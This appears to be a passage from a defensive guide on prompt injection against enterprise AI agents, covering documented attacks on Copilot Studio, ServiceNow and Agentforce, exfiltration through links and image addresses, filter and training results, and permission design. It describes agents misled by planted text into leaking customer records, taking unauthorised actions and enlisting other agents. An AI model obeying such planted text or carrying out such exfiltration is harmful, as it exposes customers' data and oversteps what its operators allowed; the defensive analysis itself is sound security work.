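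The agents' responses varied widely. An agent running on GPT-4o emailed a planted link to all the user's contacts in 92% to 98% of runs, but ran planted code in only 2% to 4%. When several agents shared the work, the same model ran the code in 72% to 80% of runs, sending out a private login key. The agent running the code never received the planted email, and the researchers suggest it accepted the request because another agent sent it. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

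The retrieval results matter more for a company with large mailboxes. A planted email will still rank high among many messages if few of them answer the question well. Attackers have to guess what someone will ask, but a finance team's routine questions are easy to predict, and a close guess may be enough. In most collections, rewording the questions reduced the retrieval rate by less than 10%.

An attacker also benefits from knowing which embedding model the company uses, since text tuned for one model often failed against another. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embedding search with keyword search or re-rank the results, and such systems may be harder to attack.

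### Rating the risk of a support email

To decide which routes in the inventory to close first, the company needs to judge how likely an attack through each one is to succeed and how much harm it would do. Van hamme and colleagues work through an example in which a developer runs an online booking service and uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to handle support email. The agent can run commands, including queries on the customer database. It can also send email and reply to the developer through the messaging app Telegram. The attacker is a customer with little technical skill who sends a support email to obtain other customers' data.

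The theft requires two things: the email must change what the agent does, and the data must get out. The researchers rate the likelihood of each as low, moderate or high, which can be counted as 1, 2 or 3. An attacker needs only one working exit, so the rating for getting data out is that of the easiest exit. Because both things must happen, the likelihood of the theft is the lower of the two ratings:

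likelihood of theft = min(agent manipulated, easiest exit)

risk = likelihood of theft × impact

Without extra controls, both likelihoods are high. The impact is also high because the data is personal, so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9, or Very High.

The developer could run the command tool in a container with no network access. This would stop commands from sending data out directly, but the risk would stay at 9 because the agent would still have an equally easy way to send it. The email tool runs outside the container, so the agent could still email the records to the attacker. It could also put data in the address of an image in its Telegram reply, and the app would load the image automatically.

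Two further controls reduce the risk to 3, or Moderate: an allow-list of recipients for outgoing email, and a filter that removes or rewrites links containing data in the agent's replies. The likelihood of manipulation remains high because the agent's job is to read customers' emails, but the likelihood of data getting out falls to low, which gives 1 × 3 = 3. This is the lowest score the scale allows for a high-impact theft, so it does not mean that the remaining risk is negligible.

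These ratings are expert judgments, not the results of attacks on a working system. Van hamme and colleagues also warn that the method may underestimate the risk when several moderately easy routes exist. Overlooking a way for data to leave would distort the result even more. If the developer had missed the links and images in Telegram replies, isolating the command tool and restricting email would have appeared to reduce the risk to 3, even though the data would have been as easy to steal as before.

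### The example company's inventory

Suppose the example company's agent displays its answers on a page that loads images, and can also send email, create spreadsheets and post in staff chat. The agent has all these tools whatever it is reading, so data could leak through the same channels in every row.

| Source | Who can write to it | Exit channels open while the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Website enquiries | Anyone on the internet | Links and images in answers, email, spreadsheet formulas, chat channels with outside members |
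| Notes in account records | Sales and support staff, and customers whose emails, chats or form entries end up there | The same |
| Credit approvals in account records | Finance staff only | The same |
| Supplier invoices | Suppliers, and anyone who emails a PDF to the accounts address | The same |
| Payment references on invoice records | Anyone who pays the company | The same |
| Staff chat | All 300 staff, guests, partner firms in shared channels, and customers whose tickets the software posts there | The same |

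Only the credit approvals are free of untrusted text. Text planted in any other row could make the agent send out data from the whole table, including the approvals. The company could shorten the third column for enquiries by giving the morning summary to a separate agent that has no email, spreadsheet or chat tools, but the company would still have to deal with links and images in the summary.

The most common omission is text that has moved from where it was first written. A supplier's words may now be in the supplier list, and a customer's words may be in an exported spreadsheet. One of Positive Security's test conversations with the bank's assistant went automatically to a human support agent. The original author still belongs in the second column after the text moves.

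Companies also tend to leave out fields that hardly seem like writing, such as payment references, file names and meeting titles. Another agent's output is easy to miss too, and it can include text from anyone whose words that agent has read. In the third column, people usually list the tools designed to send data but forget formulas, images and allowed domains that outsiders can also use.

An inventory goes out of date when someone connects a new tool, admits a guest to a channel or adds a field to a form. The company should update the affected rows before the agent reads the new text.

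## Limiting what the agent can read and whose rights it uses

A company that accepts website enquiries cannot keep strangers' text away from the agent that summarises them, but it can limit what else the agent can fetch. The first choice is whether the agent signs in with a person's account or a service account, because connected systems grant access to accounts.

### Whose rights the agent uses

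An agent can sign in as the employee using it, so planted text that misleads the agent can expose anything that employee can open. Microsoft 365 Copilot works this way. The specialist blog Office 365 IT Pros warns in *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) that a successful injection against an executive could therefore be serious.

The agent can instead use a service account, an identity that belongs to software rather than a person. If one service account handles everyone's requests, it needs enough rights for all their jobs, and a misled agent can expose all of that data. It can also leak data without an attacker. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, so it may answer. The paper defines this failure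 as a request for which

(user, data) ∉ R and (agent, data) ∈ R

where R is the set of permitted pairs. An agent that signs in as the employee cannot fail in this way, because the two have the same rights.

An injection can succeed without any such gap. As in the morning request, the employee and the agent may both have permission to read the account records that an attacker requests through a planted command. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sums up the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Correct permissions limit how much a misled agent can fetch, but keeping the fetched data inside the company requires other controls, such as blocking the routes by which data can leave or setting rules that still apply to data after the agent has read it.

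In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the employee who builds an agent (the "maker") can connect a tool with their own credentials. Everyone who uses the agent then has the maker's rights in that tool, and Microsoft warns that users might retrieve information that only the maker should see. Administrators can forbid this, but agents that run on a schedule or start by themselves then stop working, since nobody is there to sign in. Such agents depend on stored credentials, which should have as few rights as possible.

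A narrower option is to give the agent rights for one task, limited to the records and actions the task needs and expiring when it ends. This applies the principle of least privilege, which *LLM agents security duality* (2026) traces to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that an agent's access also be easy to audit and revoke.

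### How many accounts one misled request can reach

Suppose 40 of the example company's 300 staff are salespeople, each responsible for 300 of the 12,000 customer accounts. One salesperson asks for the morning summary of 25 enquiries, eight of them from existing customers. A command planted in one enquiry makes the agent fetch every account record it can.

| Whose rights the agent uses | Accounts within reach | Share of all accounts |
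|---|---|---|
| A service account that can read every account | 12,000 | 100% |
| The salesperson's | 300 | 2.5% |
| Rights issued for this summary, covering only the customers who sent enquiries | 8 | 0.07% |

If the agent uses the employee's rights, the number of accounts exposed depends on who asks. A manager who can see the accounts of eight salespeople would expose 2,400, and a finance director who can see everything would expose as many as the service account would.

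The figure for task rights depends on how the software decides which accounts the task needs. If it relies on the company name typed into the web form, an outsider could give the agent access to more accounts by naming other customers, up to Salesforce's limit of 500 web leads a day. The company could avoid this by letting the agent check only whether an enquirer's firm is a customer, without opening the record. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that the operator must set the limits, because a model that sets its own could widen them when misled.

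A query cap limits how many records the agent can fetch for one request. With a cap of 50, the first two designs would each expose 50 accounts, and the third would still expose eight. The cap has to count records across all the tool calls in a request, or the model could exceed it by making more calls. Because the cap does not limit the total over time, it mainly gives the company time to notice an attack. An attacker who obtained 50 new records with each request would need six requests to collect one salesperson's 300 records, or 240 to collect all 12,000.

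Exposure also depends on which fields the agent can read in each account. If the summary needs only each customer's name and salesperson, the company can add field-level security to its record-level limits to hide renewal prices and risk scores from the agent. A misled agent using the salesperson's rights would then expose 300 names, but not those prices or scores.

The company could also use separate agents for public and internal work. The public agent would read enquiries but have no access to accounts, and the internal agent would read accounts but no enquiries. A command planted in an enquiry could then expose only other enquirers' details. This separation fails if the internal agent reads the public agent's summaries, which may contain the planted text, or if one agent can send requests to the other.

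### Testing narrower rights

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested whether narrower rights limit the damage when a model follows planted text. Five small open-weight models worked on 128 tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments. Hagverdiyev recorded the request each model made after reading the planted text, then submitted it under a broad credential and under three kinds of credential limited to the task, so any difference in the result came from the credential.

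With the broad credential, 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. The limited credentials reduced this to zero without blocking any request that the task permitted. The models were still misled and made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, of which 1,649 succeeded under the broad credential.

The zero partly reflects Hagverdiyev's definition of a harmful request, which was one outside the task's permitted actions and resources. The limited credentials were designed to deny exactly those requests. The experiment confirms that the restrictions worked, but it did not count misuse of data that the task needed. At the example company, the eight customers' records would still be exposed. Hagverdiyev also wrote the permissions for each task by hand, which would be a lot of work for a company whose staff ask an agent for many different things.

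Common software for building agents lets developers restrict which tools an agent has, but by default it does not check the details of each call, such as the account that will receive a payment, against the operator's rules. Mellafe Zuvic found this in the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default code let a fixed, unauthorised call change the payout account, and an added check blocked the same call. A CRM agent has the same weakness if its software checks that it may use the record-lookup tool but not which customers it may look up.

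These checks may matter more for companies that choose cheaper models. Mellafe Zuvic cites a comparison of 27 models in which low-cost models attempted unauthorised actions in 60% of tests on average, and flagship models in 19%, though some flagships also had high rates.

### Old permissions that are too broad

Giving the agent the employee's rights works well only if those rights are sensible. John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that many employees can open far more than anyone intended because of sites shared with the whole company, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft considers this oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

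Before companies had agents, the effort of searching protected some sensitive files. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, said that the designers of permission systems had assumed this effort would deter curious people. Agents, he said, do not get tired or frustrated. An employee may never have opened a forgotten folder of salary reviews, but an agent with that employee's rights can find it in an ordinary search, and planted text could direct the agent to it.

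The company should therefore review permissions before connecting the agent. Microsoft recommends its SharePoint Advanced Management tools for finding overshared sites and cleaning up old data. One of them, Restricted Content Discovery, hides chosen sites from Copilot (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026, *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*). It can quickly protect a sensitive site while someone corrects the site's permissions.

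### How labels and data loss prevention restrict Copilot

Sensitivity labels and data loss prevention rules can give an assistant less access than the employee it works for. They can keep the contents of some items out of the assistant's answers even though the employee is allowed to open those items.

Some labels encrypt a document and assign separate rights for opening it (VIEW) and copying text from it (EXTRACT). Microsoft says Copilot can summarise encrypted content only if the user has EXTRACT, so someone with only VIEW must read the document without Copilot. However, when an administrator sets up such a label, the default permission level is Editor, which includes EXTRACT. If a company keeps this default, the encryption doesn't restrict Copilot's use of the document for those editors.

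A data loss prevention rule can exclude content with a given label from Copilot, even for users who have the EXTRACT right. The feature is off until an administrator configures it. According to Microsoft's documentation, the rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and the software cannot scan files that users upload with a prompt. Changes to a rule can take four hours to reach Copilot. The documentation limits the rule to files in SharePoint and OneDrive, but Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced an extension in 2026 to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location.

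A label on a SharePoint site or a team does not pass to the items inside it. If the example company labelled its finance site confidential, the rule would still miss any unlabelled invoices stored there. When the rule works, it protects against injection as a permission does, because Copilot never receives the contents. Copilot may still show a link to the file, which could reveal a sensitive file name.

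Another rule keeps outsiders' text, rather than private files, away from Copilot. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes an option to stop Copilot from processing any email from outside domains. The option entered public preview in June 2026 and is off by default. Microsoft has postponed general release to June 2027.

The drawback is that Copilot can no longer use email from customers and suppliers, including messages that arrived before the rule took effect. Office 365 IT Pros suggest using an administrative unit to apply the block only to likely targets such as executives. But Microsoft's general documentation lists these units as unsupported for Copilot rules, so a company should test this before relying on it. The block also depends on the sender's domain, so it probably wouldn't stop a supplier's invoice that an accountant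 forwards.

### The Copilot label fault of early 2026

In early 2026, a software fault let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where a data loss prevention rule should have excluded them. No injection was involved. Office 365 IT Pros reported that Microsoft's advisory of 3 February attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from those folders.

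Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft identified the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the issue on 3 February, according to The Stack, but the fix took more than two weeks to spread. By 20 February it had reached most affected environments, according to TechInformed. Microsoft later told The Stack that it had deployed the fix worldwide for enterprise customers. The company has not disclosed how many organisations were affected or when the fault began, so it may have existed before the first reports.

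Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. That is fair as far as permissions go, since the emails were the users' own. But customers had set up the rule to keep Copilot away from material that users themselves could open. While the fault lasted, confidential drafts could enter Copilot's context, where planted text might have caused Copilot to misuse them. There is no report that this happened. A company can check for such faults by labelling a harmless test email, placing copies in several folders and regularly asking Copilot about it.

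### Customer records in Copilot Studio

In 2025, Zenity attacked an agent that started work without an employee present. The agent was a simplified replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio and Microsoft had featured in a promotional video. Zenity connected the replica to Salesforce and attacked it by email. Sharbat (2025), in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, reports that, without any employee having to click anything, the replica sent the attacker a file listing which staff were responsible for which accounts, followed by dozens of full customer records from Salesforce.

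The agent accepted email from any sender, the setting Sharbat criticises most. It could also look up customer records far beyond the sender's own and send what it found to an outside address. If the lookup tool had returned only the record for the sender's verified address, the same attack would have exposed at most one customer.

Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity confirmed that its original attacks no longer worked. Microsoft did not say what it had changed, but Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter for injected text. Sharbat expects other wording to get past such a filter. The fix did not reduce the agent's access to customer records, so organizations using the agent still had to limit that access themselves.

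### ServiceNow agents that enlist other agents

AppOmni, a firm that secures business software, found a related problem in Now Assist, the agent system of ServiceNow, whose products many companies use to manage support tickets. Now Assist agents can call one another to help with a task. In AppOmni's test, an administrator used a simple ticket-sorting agent on a ticket containing planted text, and the agent called another that could read and change records. As a result, a user who could only create tickets obtained the contents of a ticket they had no permission to read.

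In other tests, AppOmni gave a malicious user the administrator role and, where outgoing email was enabled, sent data outside the company. ServiceNow's injection protection was on throughout.

Three default settings made this possible. The default language model supported "agent discovery", agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each published agent was visible to the others. The agents also ran with the rights of whoever started the conversation. This normally prevents an ordinary user from using an administrator's rights, but here the victim who started the conversation was an administrator, so the agents acted on the planted text with administrator rights.

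AppOmni recommends dividing agents into teams by task, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot call one that changes records. It also recommends requiring a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends email. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behavior was intended and updated its documentation. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, ServiceNow said it would not change the system.

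### Configuration or defaults

ServiceNow's response implies that customers are responsible for configuring their agents safely. This is partly true, since only the customer knows which employees need which records, and AppOmni agrees that settings customers control enabled its attack.

Microsoft says that Copilot Studio agents are secure by default. A new agent requires users to sign in, uses their credentials and is not shared with anyone. Makers receive a warning if they change these settings. The listed warnings cover use of the maker's credentials but not an inbox open to any sender.

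The researchers argue that most customers will keep the default settings. Aaron Costello, who made the ServiceNow discovery, told The Hacker News (2025) that it was alarming because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". He also says that even administrators are mostly unaware of the components that let the agents find one another. AppOmni and Zenity both sell products that monitor agents, so they benefit from alarm about such settings, but ServiceNow confirmed the behavior.

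The researchers have the stronger case on agent discovery. ServiceNow could keep agents apart until a customer chooses to connect them, which would be somewhat less convenient but would prevent connections that nobody knew about. For other settings, no default suits everyone. Blocking external email would make Copilot much less useful to a sales team, and blocking makers' credentials would stop unattended agents from running. Microsoft scheduled the option to block those credentials for general release in August 2026 and left it off by default.

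Microsoft has begun to take on some of the responsibility it had left to customers. It treated Zenity's finding as a critical flaw, even though the agent's open inbox was a configuration choice. Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a planned feature that would prevent people from sharing agents that rely on a maker's credentials. The feature was still in development in July 2026, so customers had to find and restrict such agents themselves.

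## Confidentiality instructions, input filters and training against injection

Even with narrow permissions, an attacker can plant a command in an enquiry to retrieve the eight customers' records that the agent needs for the example company's morning summary. The company can try to stop this by writing rules into the prompt, screening incoming text with a filter, or choosing a model trained to resist injections. Each control relies on a model to judge text correctly, and models sometimes make mistakes.

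### Confidentiality rules in the prompt

An operator can write a confidentiality rule in minutes, as a few sentences telling the agent which requests for information to decline.

In *CRMArena-Pro*, Salesforce researchers Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested how well such rules work in a CRM system. They filled two Salesforce systems with the records of invented companies, one selling to businesses (29,101 records) and the other to consumers (54,569 records). Of the benchmark's 4,280 queries, 3,800 are ordinary sales and customer service tasks. The other 480 ask for information the agent should refuse to give, such as another customer's personal details, internal performance figures or unpublished prices. A separate model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

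The researchers tested nine models with and without a confidentiality rule, using the 240 sensitive requests for the company that sold to businesses. Without the rule, no model refused more than 2.1% of the requests when each was a single message, and four refused none. The table shows the rule's effect on five of the models. "Work completed" is the average score on two kinds of customer-facing task.

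| Model | Refusals without the rule | Refusals with it | Work completed without the rule | Work completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 18.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

Even the most obedient model refused fewer than two-thirds of the requests, and its refusal rate fell to 47.9% in longer conversations. Huang and colleagues suggest that the confidentiality rule becomes less prominent as a conversation goes on.

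They also conclude that the rule reduces task completion, but the evidence is uneven. Across all nine models, task completion fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points for single messages and 2.5 points in conversations. The largest drop was 11 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash in conversations, while a few scores rose. Each score is based on only 200 questions, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

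These models are now old, and the results do not measure leaks directly, because an agent that failed to refuse may also have failed to find the right data. However, the requests came openly from the user, with no planted text and no attempt to override the rule, so an attacker could expect to do better.

Newer models do better, with or without a rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes tests in simulated workplace software for email, messaging and sales, where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions made mistakes likely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions on when the agent should get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase or sending certain messages.

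The policy reduced unauthorised transactions by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 38.0% to 7.4%, and data leaks from 14.1% to 8.8%. Its effect on leaks was smaller, possibly because an agent can easily recognise a purchase but has to work out whether data is going to the wrong reader. Better training had already removed most of the leaks in GPT-6 Astra, whose leak rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

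When an agent breaks a confidentiality rule in its prompt, the system registers no error. A database permission produces a refusal that administrators can find in a log, but the agent answers as usual. The company will notice only if someone reads the answer or software searches it for data that should not be there.

### Marking untrusted text

Operators can also mark retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. The software puts delimiters, such as a pair of tags, around the text, and the system prompt explains what they mean. David C's article for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) mentions research by Microsoft in which such marking made injections harder. But the marks are also text in the context, so a model that confuses roles can misjudge them too.

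The most thorough test of this and similar defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. It examined 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates close to zero. Their developers had typically tested them against a fixed list of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack software that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker observes how the defended system responds and revises the text. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks, but eight protected agents using simulated office tools, where the automated attacker had up to 800 tries at each task.

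One of the eight was Spotlighting, a marking technique. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from 30% to 28% and that of adaptive attacks from 100% to 99%. With GPT-5 Mini, it reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. The marks did not cause either model to complete fewer tasks, but Llama 3.3 70B's completion rate fell from 57% to 39%. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, another low-overhead measure, left adaptive attacks succeeding 95% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69% against GPT-5 Mini.

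The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the Spotlighting challenge, attacks on four of the six models succeeded more often with marking than without it. Because the participants varied in skill, this does not prove that marking does harm, but it does not show that marking protects either. Marking is worth adding because it takes so little effort, provided the company does not relax another control because of it.

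### Filters on incoming text

Many input filters are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The filter scores each message and blocks any that score above a threshold the operator sets. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine messages.

Because almost all mail is genuine, even a small rate of false alarms produces a lot of them. Suppose an inbox receives 10,000 messages a day, five of which contain injections. A filter catches 95% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages. On an average day it catches 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 attacks and flags 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 harmless messages. The share of flagged messages that are really attacks is

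4.75 / (4.75 + 100) ≈ 4.5%

so about 21 of every 22 alarms are false. Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other, as in these invented but plausible settings.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless messages flagged | Attacks missed | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | One every 20 days | 500 | 1% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | One every 4 days | 100 | 4.5% |
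| High | 80% | 0.1% | One a day | 10 | 29% |

If an employee spends two minutes checking each flagged message, the medium setting takes three and a half hours a day and the low setting almost 17. If the software deletes flagged messages unchecked, the medium setting loses 100 genuine messages a day, some of them from customers. A company could instead withhold flagged messages only from the agent and let staff read them, which would keep all its mail but lose the agent's help with those messages.

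The calculation assumes that attackers send the same kinds of text regardless of the filter. Nasr and colleagues measured what happens when attackers adapt. These are their results for four filters protecting an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Filter | Tasks completed | Success rate of a fixed attack | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
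| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely and resisted adaptive attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many tasks. PromptGuard had almost no effect on the agent's work but stopped very few attacks. Many of the successful attack texts showed no obvious sign of harm, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged more of the ordinary messages.

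The test favoured the attacker by showing it the filter's confidence score after each try, which an outsider emailing a company would not see. In the tasks where the attacker succeeded, it typically needed between 21 and 46 tries before its first success. An outsider who sent that many failed attempts to one company would set off a series of alarms, and David C recommends watching for failed attempts because attackers usually have to refine their text. But attackers who can obtain the same filter could practise on their own copy and send only the version that works.

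MELON, another of the 12 defences, checks what the agent does instead of how the text is worded. It runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the retrieved text probably prompted the call, not the user. This roughly doubles the computation. On Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Companies should therefore assume that a filter will protect them less once its design becomes public.

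Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that a small filter model may miss an injection that the larger main model can understand and follow, while a filter as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive. The article compares filters to web application firewalls, which block known attacks on websites but do not replace secure software. David C warns particularly against lists of forbidden phrases, which attackers can easily evade by rewording. He also advises buyers to distrust any product sold as able to "stop" prompt injection.

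A company learns of a filter's false alarms when staff complain about missing mail, but a missed attack produces no alarm. An attack using the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, got past Microsoft's injection classifier. A month without alarms could mean that nobody attacked or that every attack got through. The company can check the filter by regularly sending harmless test injections and counting how many it flags.

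### Training models to resist injections

Developers can also train the agent's model to ignore planted commands by showing it examples of injections and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. Only the developer can do this for a closed model, so a company using one gets this protection by choosing a model trained this way and keeping it up to date.

Early versions of this training used attacks prepared in advance. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained in this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it 96% of the time. The model had learned to resist the attacks it was shown, which Ye and colleagues would call attack memorisation. The training did not make it less useful, since it completed 73% of tasks, compared with 57% for ordinary Llama.

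Nasr and colleagues argued that training gives real robustness only when developers keep generating new attacks against the model as it learns. OpenAI had already started working this way. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI rewards for finding injections that work on the company's browser agent. OpenAI then trains the agent on the successful attacks and repeats the process. In one case, the attacker found an email that caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. In response, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent and released it to all users.

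In 2026 OpenAI applied this approach to its main models using an attacker called GPT-Red, and it reports how often GPT-Red's indirect injections succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August figures for the GPT-5.6 models, and the Astra system card gives those for September. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the scores from OpenAI's October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

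The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports results for Anthropic's models on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) summarises a coding-agent test from Anthropic's June system card.

| Model | Attacks | Attempts counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Generated by GPT-Red | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Generated by GPT-Red | 1 | 0.21% |
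| GPT-6 Sol | Generated by GPT-Red | 1 | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generated by GPT-Red | 1 | 4.20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 fixed attacks from Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 fixed attacks from Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
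| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The improvement within each test is large. GPT-Red's success rate fell by a factor of 18 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says the largest gains in its agent safety tests of Opus 5 were in injection resistance in coding, computer use and browser use. But a newer model is not necessarily more resistant. GPT-6 Luna failed 20 times as often as Astra, and its 4.20% failure rate is worse than the 2.94% reported for GPT-5.6 Luna, if OpenAI kept the test the same. A company that switches its agent to a cheaper model may lose most of this protection.

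OpenAI uses GPT-Red to both train and test its models, so their scores against it may partly reflect defenses specific to that attacker. The Gray Swan attacks came from a different source, and Astra did less well against them. Fifteen independent attempts with a 0.21% chance each would succeed at least once about 3% of the time, but the measured rate was 8.5%. The Gray Swan attacks also could not adapt to Astra, because Gray Swan collected them months before Astra's release.

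Success rates from different tests are not comparable, and a change of setting can matter more than a change of model. VentureBeat reported that 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated software through a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

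Those figures also show why nobody can calculate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for one. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 86% after only ten attempts. The actual rate was still below that after 200, so attacks probably failed almost every time on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others. A company needs to know which kind its own tasks are, and it can't learn that from an average in a system card.

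Training can also cause false alarms. According to 鲍, OpenAI found that its models sometimes mistook obstacles in its tests for prompt injections. When training fails, the agent appears to be working normally, as in the morning request, until someone notices the result.

### Whether a low success rate is enough

Neither OpenAI nor the NCSC's David C expects a complete solution to prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", compared it to scams and social engineering, and said its nature made firm guarantees difficult. David C wrote the same month that it "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. In his view, filters, training and delimiters all try to add a boundary between instructions and data that the model lacks.

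They draw different lessons from this. OpenAI is optimistic that finding attacks early and training against them will keep reducing the real risk, and it wants people to trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Companies already accept that some employees will fall for a fraudulent email, so an agent that fails less often than employees do might be an acceptable risk. Later results have strengthened this argument. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, although that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

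In an optimistic case, the inbox of 10,000 messages would receive five injections a day. At GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate of 3.77%, one would succeed about every five days. At GPT-6 Astra's 0.21%, one would succeed every 95 days. If a filter also caught 95% of the attacks before they reached Astra, one would succeed about every five years.

The last figure holds only if the filter and the model fail independently, and a determined attacker looks for text that defeats both. Nasr and colleagues found such text even when they combined several filters. Their study is more than a year old and newer models have surpassed the ones it tested, so its 90% success rates are weak evidence about current models. Its argument about testing has held up better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which studied jailbreaks rather than injections in three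 recent Anthropic models, found that fixed disguises almost never worked and that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

A company that chooses a well-trained model should see far fewer successes from the untargeted attacks that most companies will receive. No published success rate guarantees protection against an attacker who wants one particular company's data and can keep trying. Confidentiality also differs from most risks that companies manage as averages, because a company cannot undo the leak of a customer list the way a bank can refund a fraudulent payment.

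How much a successful attack matters depends on what it exposes. At the example company, one success every 95 days might be tolerable if it exposed only the eight accounts needed for the morning summary, but ruinous if it exposed all 12,000. David C recommends using ordinary code to limit what the agent can do, and says a language model may not be suitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Nasr and colleagues did not test one group of defences, which fix the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the tests. However, these designs suit fewer kinds of work.

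## Blocking the ways out of a CRM agent: the Agentforce disclosures

Even if planted text gets past the filter and misleads the model, the attacker still has to get the data out. Ordinary code can block that step whatever the planted text contains, but only if someone has found every exit channel. Between September 2025 and September 2026, three security firms each disclosed a different way to get customer data out of Salesforce's Agentforce. All three attacks began in a public enquiry form, and the later two each used an exit that Salesforce's earlier fixes had not closed.

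### How data leaves in a web address

A web address names a server and can also carry data for it. When someone searches a shop's website, for example, the search words usually appear in the address of the results page. Any program that loads an address sends all of it to the server, whose owner can read it in a log. If a misled agent writes an address that names an outsider's server and contains customers' renewal prices, the prices reach that server as soon as something loads the address, even if the server sends nothing back.

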